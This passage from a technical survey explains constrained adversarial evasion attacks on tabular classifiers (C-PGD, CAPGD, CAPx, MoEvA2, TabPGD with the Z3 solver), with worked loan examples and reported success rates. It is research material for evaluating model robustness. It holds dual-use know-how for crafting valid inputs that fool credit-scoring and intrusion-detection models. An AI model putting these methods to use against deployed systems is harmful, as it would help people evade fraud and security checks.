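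The first step starts from a valid loan, where the penalty is at its minimum and software usually computes a slope of zero. C-PGD therefore raises the amount and lowers the instalment, as PGD would. In the second step, the combined slope is 2 − 0.86 = 1.14 for the amount and −0.3 + 1 = 0.7 for the instalment, so both rise, as the formula requires. But they rise by the same α, and the instalment takes about 15 steps to reach the correct value, which it then overshoots slightly. Landing within half a cent of the correct instalment would require a step size below about 0.00007.

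### How heavy a penalty has to be

In the example, the penalty was steep enough to reverse the instalment's direction, but C-PGD's objective doesn't guarantee this. Suppose u measures how far a record oversteps a constraint u ≤ 0, the loss is 3u, and the budget allows u up to 5. The penalty for positive u is u, so C-PGD maximises 3u − u = 2u. The maximum is at u = 5, where the record is as invalid as the budget allows.

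With a weight w on the penalty, the objective for positive u is (3 − w)u. Any w above 3 moves the best point to u = 0, the solution to the constrained problem. A penalty is exact if some finite weight achieves this. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) defines the exact penalty parameter as the greatest lower bound of the weights that are large enough. For well-behaved constraints and penalties like those in the table, the weight must be above the largest Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable loss would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly, which is 3 in this example.

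Exactness depends on the penalty having a sharp corner where it reaches zero. With the smooth penalty ½u², the objective 3u − ½wu² peaks at a violation of u = 3/w, which is 3 for a weight of 1, 0.03 for a weight of 100 and 0.0003 for a weight of 10,000, but never zero. A smooth penalty is flat where it reaches zero, so it cannot offset a loss that is still rising there. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) shows that smooth penalties generally fail to be exact for this reason. C-PGD's penalties have the corner, but not enough weight to be exact.

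The right penalty weight depends on the slope of the loss, which varies with the model and the record, so nobody can look it up. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) notes that the threshold is unknown in practice, so its method solves a series of problems with increasing weights.

A fixed weight can also be too large for part of a run. Cross-entropy is almost flat when the model is very confident in the correct class. At 99.9% confidence, a margin with slope 5 gives a cross-entropy slope of only 0.005. A single violated constraint whose penalty has slope 1 then determines the direction of the step, and the attack moves back towards the original record. Once confidence falls to 20%, the cross-entropy slope is 4 and the loss outweighs the penalty.

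Capping the loss, as Liang and colleagues do for their solver, removes part of this problem. If the loss cannot exceed 0.01 and penalties cannot be negative, loss minus penalties cannot exceed 0.01 either, and it equals 0.01 only at a record that is valid and misclassified by at least that margin. If such a record exists within the budget, it maximises the objective for any positive penalty weight, though the attack may still get stuck before reaching it.

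### Branches, units and whole numbers

The gradient of a minimum is the gradient of its smaller part, so an attack on an "or" follows only the nearest branch. Suppose the term of the valid 36-month loan of 10,000 is changed to 60 months and nothing else changes. The 60-month branch then has a penalty of 109.70, because the instalment is too high by that amount, while the 36-month branch has a penalty of 24, for the 24 extra months. The penalty therefore pulls the term back to 36. Lowering the instalment would also make the loan valid, but the gradient does not point in that direction.

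This result comes from treating a one-month violation and a one-dollar violation as equal. With both features scaled from 0 to 1, at a term of 60 months the 60-month case has a penalty of 0.073 and the 36-month case has a penalty of 1, so the gradient now leads to the valid 60-month loan. The gradient switches from one case to the other at a term of about 49 months.

Units also affect which constraint has the most influence on a feature that several constraints share. If an attack works on rescaled features but computes the instalment penalty in dollars, that penalty has a slope of 1,500 along the instalment, while a rule about shares may have a slope of 1. C-PGD's sign step keeps only the sign of the summed slopes, so the rule about shares does not affect the instalment until the instalment formula holds. Dividing each penalty by the size of a typical violation or giving each constraint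 its own weight would help.

Penalties for type constraints have a slope, but it doesn't guide the attack well. The penalty for a whole number is the distance to the nearest whole number, which pulls a count of 3.4 back to 3 whether or not 4 would fool the classifier. One-hot groups are worse. To change a loan's purpose from debt to car, a gradient attack must move gradually from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Halfway, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the columns still add up to 1, but each of the two fractions has a penalty of 0.5, so the total penalty rises to 1 before it falls again. Rounding after the attack gives valid types, but may break relations that held before.

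### What C-PGD achieved

In 2021, C-PGD had a 9.85% success rate on the LCLD loan data but found no successful attacks on the CTU-13 botnet data. MoEvA2, which uses the same penalties but keeps them separate from the loss, succeeded on every CTU-13 record. More iterations hardly helped C-PGD. Its success rate on LCLD was 8.88% after 500 iterations and 10.75% after 2,000, and on CTU-13 it stayed at zero.

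Simonetto and colleagues blame the CTU-13 failure on its 360 constraints, each of which adds a term with "diverse, non-co-linear, or even opposed gradients". The penalties clearly interfered, since plain PGD changed the label of every botnet record, while C-PGD changed only 17.57% and still produced no valid record. But conflicting gradients cannot be the whole explanation. A sum of convex penalties is convex, so careful descent on the penalties alone would satisfy all the linear relations, however many there are. Sign steps, whole-number features and the fixed weight are equally plausible causes, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

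Because C-PGD is a weak attack, a defence tested only with it can look stronger than it is. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan model on examples from MoEvA2, C-PGD's success rate fell to 2.70%, but MoEvA2 still succeeded on 85.20% of the loans. When they instead added their engineered features and constraints, C-PGD's success rate fell to zero, while MoEvA2's was still 80.43%.

C-PGD did even worse in 2024, when Simonetto and colleagues ran it on five newer models per dataset. It had no effect on any loan or botnet model, and the largest drop in accuracy was 4.9 points, on a phishing model. They suspected that C-PGD failed because it uses a fixed schedule of step sizes, does not adjust to whether the loss is improving, does not check the constraints between iterations, and starts only from the original record.

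The schedule may explain much of this result by itself. For a run of K iterations, step k has size

ε · 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The 2021 experiments used 1,000 iterations, which gives 142 steps of size ε/10 before the first reduction. The 2024 experiments used ten, so every step was a tenth as long as the one before. If each step's direction has length 1, all ten steps together cover only about 11% of the budget. The 2024 comparison is therefore hard on C-PGD, although CAPGD also had only ten iterations and did far better with adaptive steps.

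The penalty table has remained in use after C-PGD. Zeng and colleagues' 2026 list of constrained attacks includes two that use it, CAPGD and MoEvA2. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same table and penalised loss to models that learn from examples supplied at prediction time.

### Adjusting the weights during the attack

Nishad and colleagues replace the fixed weight with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method that combines multipliers with squared penalties. Their attack on single records, CAPx, looks for the smallest valid perturbation that changes the label. It treats the label change as a constraint, alongside the validity constraints g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j.

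The derivation begins by turning each inequality into an equation with a slack variable φ_j ≥ 0, which takes up the unused room:

g_j(x + δ) + φ_j − b_j = 0.

For a borrower with 8 open accounts out of 10, the rule "open − total ≤ 0" has a slack of 2. For any given δ, a short calculation gives the best slack, so it drops out of the problem. What remains of constraint j is the residual

r_j = max( g_j(x + δ) − b_j, −λ_j/ρ_j ),

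where λ_j is the constraint's multiplier and ρ_j its penalty weight. With the wrong-label condition included among the constraints, CAPx minimises

½‖δ‖² + Σ_j ( λ_j·r_j + ½ρ_j·r_j² )

over δ, while it adjusts the multipliers to increase the same quantity. It starts with δ = 0, multipliers close to zero and weights of 1, and then repeats these updates:

1. Move δ one gradient step downhill.
2. Replace each λ_j with λ_j + ρ_j·r_j. A broken constraint's multiplier grows with the violation, and a constraint with plenty of room gets a multiplier of 0.
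3. At regular intervals, multiply the weights by a factor above 1, up to a cap such as 10,000.

At the end, CAPx returns the best perturbation from any iteration, which need not be the last.

In the example with loss 3u and constraint u ≤ 0, starting with λ = 0 and ρ = 1, the method minimises −3u + ½u² and reaches u = 3, which is invalid. The multiplier update then gives λ = 0 + 1·3 = 3. Near zero, the new objective is −3u + 3u + ½u² = ½u², which is lowest at u = 0. A smooth penalty alone would need an infinite weight to reach u = 0, because its slope is zero at the boundary. The right multiplier adds a constant slope there, so a weight of 1 is enough.

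This calculation minimises fully before each multiplier update. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which brought the method to images, found full minimisation too slow because attacks typically run for only a few hundred iterations. CAPx takes a single gradient step per update, so it updates the multipliers at points that are not yet optimal.

Separate weights suit constraints with different units, but increasing the weights doesn't guarantee validity. *A universal convergence theorem for primal-dual penalty and augmented Lagrangian methods* (2024) studies a related method and proves that its weights can stay bounded only if the penalty function is exact over the whole problem. Nishad and colleagues cap the weights, but a constraint may still be broken when its weight reaches the cap.

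### CAPx against evolutionary search

Nishad and colleagues compared CAPx with MoEvA2 on LCLD, IDS (network traffic), IoMT (traffic from medical devices), and SWaT and WADI (sensor readings from two water plants). The L_2 budget was 0.4. In the smaller setting, both attacks ran for 300 iterations and MoEvA2 kept 64 candidates. In the larger one, they ran for 625 iterations and MoEvA2 kept 640. The last column of the table shows CAPX, a universal version of CAPx.

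| Dataset | CAPx, small | MoEvA2, small | CAPx, large | MoEvA2, large | CAPX, one change for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 45.2% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 69.4% | 2.9% |
| IDS | 83.8% | 63.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 58.3% |
| IoMT | 97.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 75.4% |
| SWaT | 91.2% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 49.6% |
| WADI | 25.6% | 3.8% | 28.8% | 28.0% | 12.2% |

In the smaller setting, CAPx did better than MoEvA2 on every dataset. In the larger one, the two were within about a point of each other on four datasets, and MoEvA2 was clearly better on LCLD, which has the non-linear relations. However, MoEvA2 was slower. At the reported speeds on a CPU alone, 625 iterations on LCLD take about three and a half minutes with CAPx and about 21 minutes with MoEvA2.

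These rates are not comparable with the 2021 results, even for MoEvA2. Nishad and colleagues attacked approved loans, so a success means getting a good loan refused. Few borrowers would want this, and it is difficult to achieve because the classifier almost never refuses a loan. It approves 97% of all loans and refuses only about 7% of the bad ones.

The experiments also test the growing weights less than the algorithm suggests. On IoMT, SWaT and WADI, Nishad and colleagues kept the weights at 1 because that worked well. For the two water plants, the only validity constraint was one linear condition estimated from the data. CAPx has therefore not been tested on anything like the 360 relations that C-PGD failed on.

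CAPX looks for one perturbation that works when added to any record of a class. It uses the same objective, summed over a training set of up to 400 records, with a separate multiplier for each record-constraint pair. The table gives its success on 3,000 unseen records. The best earlier method, ConAML, reached 35.1% on IoMT and at most 10.7% elsewhere, and took at least 45 times as long.

The low rate on LCLD is expected given the instalment formula. If the perturbation raises every loan by 500 dollars, the instalment has to rise by 16.61 dollars for a loan at 1% a month over 36 months, and by a different amount at another interest rate or term. One fixed perturbation cannot produce both increases, so it probably has to leave these features unchanged.

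Both attacks require differentiable constraints, and the form of a constraint can disable its multiplier. The squared condition on the loan term, (T − 36)²·(T − 60)² ≤ 0, has a gradient of zero at both valid terms, so its multiplier has no effect there. The equation (T − 36)·(T − 60) = 0 allows the same terms but has a slope of −24 at 36 and 24 at 60, so its multiplier can hold the term in place. Neither form helps an attack move from one term to the other.

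### General-purpose constrained solvers

An evaluator can give the loss and the constraints to a general solver instead of building a specialised attack. Many solvers require every function to be smooth, which rules out absolute values, maximums and networks with ReLU units. Liang and colleagues use PyGRANSO, which accepts functions with corners and computes their gradients automatically.

PyGRANSO also uses an exact penalty, but it chooses the weight as it runs. It multiplies the objective by a factor μ and leaves the penalties unscaled, so lowering μ has the same effect as raising the penalty weight. Before each step, it predicts how much the step would reduce the violation. If the predicted reduction is too small, PyGRANSO calculates the step it would take with μ = 0, which ignores the objective, and lowers μ until the actual step would achieve a set fraction of the μ = 0 step's reduction.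 In the slope-3 example, μ has to fall below 1/3, which takes two halvings from 1.

μ can only go down, so an objective that starts out too small stays too small. When the objective was a distance of about 0.01, Liang and colleagues had to multiply it by the square root of the number of pixel values to restore the balance.

Each step requires solving a smaller optimisation problem that grows with the number of constraints, and a photograph has two limits for every pixel value. Liang and colleagues reduce the number of constraints by constraint folding. They write each equation h = 0 as abs(h) ≤ 0 and each inequality c ≤ 0 as max(c, 0) ≤ 0, the same expressions as in the 2021 table. They then combine a group of these into a single constraint by taking the L_2 norm. The folded constraint holds exactly when all its parts do. Violations of 3 and 4 fold into one violation of 5, whereas adding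 them, as in the 2021 table, gives 7.

The solver has an advantage when projection has no formula. In one test, the budget limited a perceptual distance, which compares two images by a neural network's internal responses to them. PyGRANSO with folding and the margin loss found a valid attack on all 5,000 images. A penalty-based attack designed for this distance succeeded on 97.0%. A faster version succeeded on 56.8%, and 41.6% of its outputs broke the distance limit. The budget was far above the smallest successful change for the images that Liang and colleagues checked, so a good solver should come close to 100%. On ordinary L_p budgets, PyGRANSO was about as effective as an adaptive version of PGD when it used the margin loss, but roughly ten times slower.

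All of these tests used images, and two of the settings would need changing for loans or network traffic. Liang and colleagues accept a total violation of up to 0.01. If instalments of 0 to 1,500 dollars are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that would allow an error of 15 dollars. Limiting the error to half a cent would require a tolerance of about 0.000003. Folding could also do harm when there are hundreds of linear relations, because the gradient of a folded constraint gives only one combined direction, whereas a solver that handles each relation separately can calculate a step that satisfies all of them at once.

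## Projection, repair and constraint solvers

Projection and repair change a point until it satisfies the constraints, much as PGD moves a point back into the norm ball after each step. A penalty only pushes the attack towards valid records and may never produce one. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 19 studies that enforce constraints explicitly, and 14 of them use projection.

### A ball and a box

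The simplest case combines a size limit, which defines a ball around x, with a lower and an upper bound for each feature. The bounds form a box, with sides running from 0 to 1 if the features are rescaled to that range. Projecting onto the ball or the box alone is easy, but doing one after the other does not always give the nearest point in both. The table shows this for x = (0.9, 0.5) and ε = 0.4, where u is the point to project.

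| Norm of the ball | u | Ball, then box | Box, then ball | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | (1.3, 0.95) | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) |
| L_2 | (1.3, 0.95) | (1.0, 0.799) | (0.987, 0.890) | (1.0, 0.887) |
| L_1 | (1.3, 0.7) | (1.0, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.7) | (1.0, 0.7) |
| L_1 | (1.3, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.75) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.8) |

An L_∞ ball is itself a box, so each feature must stay within two intervals. Clipping a value to one interval and then the other gives the same result as clipping it to their overlap, and Liang and colleagues prove that this is exact in either order.

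With an L_2 ball, clipping to the box and projecting onto the ball gives a point inside both sets, whichever is done first. Clipping never moves a feature further from x, and projecting onto the ball shrinks δ, which moves the point straight towards x, itself inside the box. Neither order gives the nearest point in general, but Liang and colleagues observed that clipping to the box first approximates it much better, and AutoAttack uses that order.

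The L_1 ball causes the most trouble. Projecting onto it reduces every change by the same amount until the changes add up to ε. For u = (1.3, 0.7), the changes of 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.3 and 0.1. The box then cuts the 0.3 to 0.1, so the result uses only 0.2 of the budget of 0.4, although the second feature could have kept its change of 0.2. Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the ball and then the box never ends up further from x in L_1 distance than the exact projection, and ends up strictly closer under weak conditions. The attack therefore misses the outer part of the allowed set. Reversing the order does not always solve this, as the last row of the table shows.

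Croce and Hein's exact method takes the box into account while it divides up the budget. Let γ_i be the distance that feature i can move towards u_i before it hits the side of the box. The method looks for the λ ≥ 0 at which

Σ_i max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, γ_i)) = ε,

and moves each feature towards u_i by its own term in the sum. (If the sum is already at most ε at λ = 0, it uses λ = 0.) In the last row of the table, γ = (0.1, 0.5) and λ = 0.2, so the features move by 0.1 and 0.3. The sum falls in straight pieces as λ grows, with at most two bends per feature, so a program can sort the bends and walk through them until it finds the right piece. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as d log d for d features, the same as for the L_1 ball alone. In Croce and Hein's tests on images, exact projection improved nearly every attack they tried.

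### Alternating projections and Dykstra's algorithm

Relations between features make the allowed set more complicated than a ball and a box, and usually no formula gives the nearest point. Each linear relation is easy to handle by itself, though. If a point u violates a·u ≤ b, the nearest point that satisfies it is

u − a·(a·u − b)/‖a‖².

The method of alternating projections projects onto each constraint set in turn and repeats. If the sets are closed and convex and have a point in common, the method converges to such a point, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose two features must satisfy f_2 ≤ 10 and f_1 + f_2 ≤ 15, and the attack is at (8, 12). Projecting onto the first rule gives (8, 10). The sum is then 3 too high, so projecting onto the second rule takes 1.5 off each feature and gives (6.5, 8.5). This point satisfies both rules, so the method stops there, at a distance of 3.81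 from the start. The nearest valid point is (5.5, 9.5), at a distance of 3.54.

Lowering f_2 to 10 was unnecessary, because the rule about the sum would have brought it below 10 anyway. Dykstra's algorithm can undo such moves. It stores what each projection removed and adds it back before the next projection onto the same set. Here it adds the 2 it took off f_2 to (6.5, 8.5), which gives (6.5, 10.5), then projects to (6.5, 10) and stores the 0.5 it removed. It then adds back the 1.5 per feature that the rule about the sum removed, and projects (8, 11.5) to (5.75, 9.25). The third round gives (5.5, 9.5), and further rounds change nothing. For closed convex sets with a common point, Dykstra's algorithm converges to the common point nearest the starting point, although it can need many rounds.

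The points in an L_2 ball that satisfy the linear relations of CTU-13 or WiDS form a convex set, so Dykstra's algorithm could project onto it if all features were continuous. C-PGD and CAPGD do not use this algorithm. It would be worth trying on CTU-13, where neither attack found a valid example, though the whole-number features would still need separate treatment.

Both methods rely on convexity because projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of that set, and so never further from a record that satisfies all the rules. Without convexity, this can fail. Suppose f_1 and f_2 must be whole numbers with 5·f_2 = 2·f_1, which allows (0, 0) and (5, 2), among others. From (2, 1), the nearest point on the line is about (2.07, 0.83), and the nearest pair of whole numbers to that is (2, 1) again. Alternating projections therefore cycle between these two invalid points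 forever.

No projection method can be both fast and exact for every Ω unless P = NP. The earlier construction turns a Boolean formula F into validity constraints. The point to project has every variable of F at one half and the switch z at 1. Every combination of zeros and ones is equally far from the halves, so only z affects the distance, and the nearest valid record has z = 1 exactly when F is satisfiable. Projection can therefore be NP-hard even without a classifier.

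### Recomputing a feature

Many relations define one feature in terms of others, as the instalment formula does, so repair can recompute that feature. For a loan, it keeps the amount, rate and term from the attack and recomputes the instalment. The result satisfies the formula however curved the surface of valid loans is, and repair needs one evaluation of the formula instead of a search.

Repair can push a step over the budget because it does not look for the nearest valid point. Suppose the constraint is f_3 = f_1 + f_2, the starting point is x = (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) and the L_2 budget is 0.1. The step (0.07, 0.07, 0) has length 0.099, within the budget, but breaks the constraint. Recomputing f_3 changes the step to (0.07, 0.07, 0.14), which is valid but has length 0.171.

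Projecting onto the plane f_3 = f_1 + f_2 first and onto the ball second avoids this. The nearest point on the plane spreads the correction over all three features, giving a change of about (0.023, 0.023, 0.047) with length 0.057. If that point were outside the ball, the second projection would move it straight towards x, and it would stay on the plane because x is on the plane too. This order only works for an L_2 ball. With an L_∞ ball of the same size, clipping (0.07, 0.07, 0.14) gives (0.07, 0.07, 0.1), which breaks the equation.

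Repair also takes no account of the classifier, so it can reverse the gain from a gradient step. In the scaled loan example from the discussion of penalties, the correct instalment rises by 0.86 for each unit of the amount. Suppose the loss rises by 0.2 per unit increase in the amount and by 0.3 per unit decrease in the instalment. A gradient step raises the amount, and repair then raises the instalment to match. The net change in the loss is 0.2 − 0.86·0.3, or about −0.06, per unit of the amount, so the step makes the attack worse. Computing the instalment inside the differentiated function avoids this, because the gradient for the amount then includes the effect of the instalment and has the correct sign.

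### Repair before or after the ball

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues had C-PGD repair each point and then project it onto the ball. The result always stays within the budget, but the projection can violate constraints that the repair had satisfied. In the earlier credit file, for example, halving a valid change can leave the share of open accounts inconsistent with the two counts.

The same problem may explain why C-PGD stopped working on loans when the data included the engineered binary features described earlier. Repair can easily set such a feature to its correct value. But flipping it from 0 to 1 changes it by 1, and the budget was 0.2, so the projection would reduce the feature to a fraction of at most 0.2.

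CAPGD, which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, projects first and repairs afterwards. The repaired equations then hold, but the point may lie outside the ball. If an attack spends a budget of 0.5 entirely on the loan amount, recomputing the instalment raises the size of the change to 0.66. To stay within 0.5 after repair, the amount can move by at most 0.38. CAPGD's final check rejects points outside the ball, so this cannot inflate the reported success, but it can cost the attack some records. As printed, the algorithm also keeps the point with the highest loss without checking its distance, so a point outside the ball can replace a usable one. (The 2024 paper writes C-PGD with the repair last too, which does not match the 2021 formula.)

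With either order, the result can still violate constraints that the repair does not cover. CAPGD's operator handles equations of the form f = ψ by setting f to the value of ψ. A recomputed instalment, for example, may exceed its upper bound or break an inequality that involves it. If one recomputed feature depends on another, the program must also compute the other first.

### How CAPGD works

CAPGD maximises the same objective as C-PGD, the loss minus penalties, but starts with a step size of 2ε and adjusts it at fixed checkpoints. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the objective, or if it left the step size unchanged at that checkpoint and the best objective value has not improved since. With ten iterations, the checkpoints fall after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Even if CAPGD halves the step size every time, the last step has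 size ε/16, compared with one ten-billionth of ε for the tenth step on C-PGD's fixed schedule.

Each iteration also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. CAPGD first takes an ordinary projected gradient step from x^k to a provisional point z. It then computes

x^(k+1) = R( Π( x^k + 0.75·(z − x^k) + 0.25·(x^k − x^(k−1)) ) ),

where Π projects onto the ball and R is the repair. The new point therefore combines three quarters of the current step with a quarter of the last move, which smooths out a path that would otherwise zigzag.

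Finally, CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball. The original record is valid, but an attack that starts there can get stuck nearby. Starting from a random point lets the attack search a different part of the ball, although that point almost never satisfies an equation until R recomputes the features.

With these changes, across all the datasets and models, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records on which both C-PGD and LowProFool, an older gradient attack for tabular data, failed. CAPGD also succeeded on all 132 records on which C-PGD succeeded and all 3 on which LowProFool did. On one phishing model, robust accuracy was 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

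Simonetto and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives robust accuracy for some of their models, so a higher number means a weaker attack.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from x | No random start | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
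| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 38.3% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 34.6% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 42.3% |

Removing the repair weakened the attack on the loan models but had almost no effect on URL and WiDS, probably because R acts only on equations that define a feature. The instalment formula is such an equation, but the URL relations that the paper describes are inequalities and if-then rules. On URL and WiDS, the adaptive steps mattered most. The columns for the two starts are harder to interpret because removing a start also halves the number of attempts.

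The version without repair still succeeded on more than half of the loans that TabNet had classified correctly, which is surprising because a gradient step rarely lands within a cent of the right instalment. The paper describes this version as lacking repair "at each iteration", so it may still have repaired the final point. It may also have changed only features that do not appear in any equation.

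Every version of CAPGD left accuracy on CTU-13 unchanged, so the ablation is uninformative for that dataset. More iterations did not help there either. On the other datasets, increasing the iterations from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy by at most 3.5 points when evolutionary search followed CAPGD.

### Attacking first and calling a solver afterwards

A constraint solver takes a set of formulas and looks for values that satisfy them all. It can handle whole numbers and "or", which the projection methods cannot, so one appealing approach is to run an ordinary attack that ignores the constraints and then use a solver to repair the result.

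In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried this with PGD and Gurobi, a commercial solver for mathematical programming. PGD found a record that the classifier mislabelled, and Gurobi then looked for a valid record close to it and within the budget. The attack never succeeded on either dataset. On CTU-13, the solver found a valid record every time, but the classifier labelled them all correctly. On LCLD, it found a valid record within the budget for only 2.43% of the loans, and the classifier labelled those correctly too.

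For LCLD, a valid record within the budget always existed, because the original loan is itself one. The low figure must therefore be due to the solver or to how the researchers set up the problem. The non-linear instalment formula may have contributed, since it is much harder for such a solver than the linear relations.

The failure on CTU-13 is more instructive. The solver's objective does not include the classifier, so the solver removes whatever makes the record invalid, even if that is what fooled the model. Take x = (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) again, with f_3 = f_1 + f_2 and an L_2 budget of 0.1, and suppose the classifier misclassifies a record when 3·f_1 − f_3 exceeds 0.3. The original record scores 0.2. The gradient points towards a higher f_1 and a lower f_3, and the step (0.07, 0, −0.07) raises the score to 0.48. The nearest valid record differs from the original by (0.023, −0.047, −0.023)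 and scores only 0.293, so the classifier is correct again.

The change (0.07, −0.07, 0) is a valid attack that leaves the sum at 0.4 and gives a score of 0.41. PGD would not find it on its own, because the score does not depend on f_2 and so the gradient with respect to f_2 is zero. An attack that projects after every step succeeds. The projected point uses only 0.057 of the 0.1 budget, so the attack can take the same step again, project onto the plane and shrink the change to length 0.1. This gives the change (0.041, −0.082, 0.041), with a score of 0.36.

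Zeng and colleagues' loan experiment, described earlier, also suggests this, because recomputing the instalment after every step worked far better than discarding invalid records at the end. However, the experiment did not compare repair after every step with repair only at the end.

### TabPGD and Z3

Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the solver at the end but changed the attack before it. Their attack, TabPGD, scales each numerical feature's step to that feature's range, so that steps in income and age are comparable. After each step, it rounds the features that must be whole numbers. For each categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. The one-hot columns are therefore always valid, and a category can change without passing through fractional values.

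The rounding must be more complicated than the paper describes. Each step is 1/3,000 of a feature's range, so rounding to the nearest whole number would undo every step on any count with a range below 1,500. The program presumably rounds away from the current value or carries the fraction over to the next step.

TabPGD stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. The feature-freezing procedure described earlier then runs it again, up to 30 times. Freezing reduces the number of features changed, and it also helps with validity, because a relation that held among a group of features still holds if none of them change.

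The last stage calls Z3, a solver for logical formulas that include arithmetic. The formulas contain the constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from training data, the feature types and the size limit. The program ranks the features from least to most constrained and lets Z3 choose new values for only the first few, while the rest keep the values that TabPGD gave them. Freeing more features never makes the formulas harder to satisfy, so the program uses binary search to find the smallest number that works, up to half of all features.

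Z3 returns any values that satisfy the formulas, whether or not they are near TabPGD's result, so this is not projection in the strict sense. The record stays close to that result only because most features are fixed. The search can also free more features than necessary, because it uses a single ranking and a smaller group that skips a highly ranked feature might have worked.

The table shows how Z3 changed TabPGD's results on three datasets: phishing pages, bank customers who may buy a product, and adults whose income may exceed a threshold. The target was a plain neural network.

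| Dataset | Valid, before and after Z3 | Mislabelled, before and after Z3 | Both, before and after Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 49.6%, 93.3% | 94.0%, 63.5% | 47.4%, 58.5% |
| Bank | 16.2%, 66.4% | 78.1%, 44.7% | 16.0%, 27.3% |
| Adult | 20.8%, 61.7% | 87.5%, 65.2% | 20.4%, 32.4% |

Z3 still undid many attacks. On the bank data, the share of mislabelled records fell by 33 points. But enough records became valid and stayed mislabelled to raise the overall success rate on all three datasets. Against TabNet, the success rates after Z3 were 44.1% for phishing, 17.6% for the bank data and 43.7% for the income data.

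Ordinary PGD followed by the same solver reached only 2.3%, 14.1% and 8.5% against the plain network. The last two figures mean little, because this network mislabels 11.0% of the bank records and 13.9% of the income records without any attack. The comparison also disadvantages PGD, whose L_∞ budget of 100 could leave the solver with records very far from valid ones.

Without Z3, freezing features raised success on phishing from 19.3% to 47.4%. With Z3, freezing lowered TabPGD's success from 67.0% to 58.5% and made little difference on the other two datasets. Freezing is therefore mainly useful for attackers who want to change few features or who have no constraints to give to a solver. It also shortens the running time of the solver, which is the slowest part of the attack.

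The result also depends on how strict the constraints are. With the looser Boolean clauses of Sheatsley and colleagues, the same procedure succeeded on 87.6% of the phishing records. Their earlier attacks had reached a success rate of 60.0%, and they had concluded from this that such constraints make models considerably more robust.

A solver can also treat the classifier as one more constraint and search directly for a record that is both valid and mislabelled. Liang and colleagues note that mixed-integer programming, which handles whole numbers along with linear relations, can find the exact smallest successful change for some small networks. This attack would not lose the wrong label during projection, because the solver would return only records that the classifier gets wrong. Hardness results for ReLU networks suggest that the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network.

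### Attacks that promise valid records

Newer methods try to make any existing attack produce valid records. In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) present TCGE, an algorithm that applies the largest perturbation the constraints allow. They added it to several existing attacks, including some that cannot see inside the model, in four domains. They report that every output was valid, the extra running time was small, and TCGE was more effective than an attack designed for constrained data.

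An attack can avoid violating an inequality by shortening its step. If a borrower has 8 open accounts out of 10 and an attack tries to add 3 open accounts, the largest valid step adds 2. Shortening a step does not help with an equation, because even a very short step off the surface breaks it. A method for equations therefore has to change the dependent features together, as repair does. TCGE covers non-linear relations and dependencies between features, so it must do more than shorten steps.

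Silva and colleagues added a step to existing attacks that keeps each one-hot group valid, with exactly one 1, and it took little extra time. But the altered network records used categories that no clean sample in their test had used. A valid group can still encode a category that is impossible given the rest of the record, such as SSH in a record whose protocol is UDP.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes CARDIFF, which uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data. CARDIFF refines records repeatedly to reduce the sum of the squared violations of six LCLD relations. In a comparison with PGD, C-PGD and CAPGD, it left about a tenth as much violation as the next-best attack, while robust accuracy was about the same as under PGD.

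A record with a smaller violation can still be invalid. Cutting the error in a loan's instalment from ten dollars to one makes the violation ten times smaller, but a lender's system can still reject the loan. The match with PGD's robust accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because plain PGD produced no valid loans in 2021. If this comparison had counted invalid records as failed attacks, PGD would probably have had no effect on accuracy.

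## Search without gradients

A gradient attack moves a record along a path, and on constrained data much of that path can be invalid. A search attack proposes complete records, evaluates them and keeps the promising ones. If the budget allows it, a search can go from a 36-month loan to a 60-month loan without passing through 48 months. It also needs only the values of the score and the penalties, so it works on classifiers that have no useful gradient.

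The difficulty then is generating good candidates. A 60-month loan of 10,000 is valid only if the same candidate also lowers the instalment to 222.44, and a random draw will almost never produce that exact amount. Search attacks therefore differ mainly in how they generate candidates and which imperfect ones they keep.

### MoEvA2

MoEvA2, which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines, alters and selects them. For each candidate x′ it computes three numbers and tries to make all of them small:

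- the classifier's score for the critical class, h(x′);
- the distance from the original record, ‖x′ − x‖_p;
- the sum of the penalties for all formulas in Ω.

The population starts as identical copies of the original record. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than starting from random records. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the improvement to the original already being valid. Each generation has three steps.

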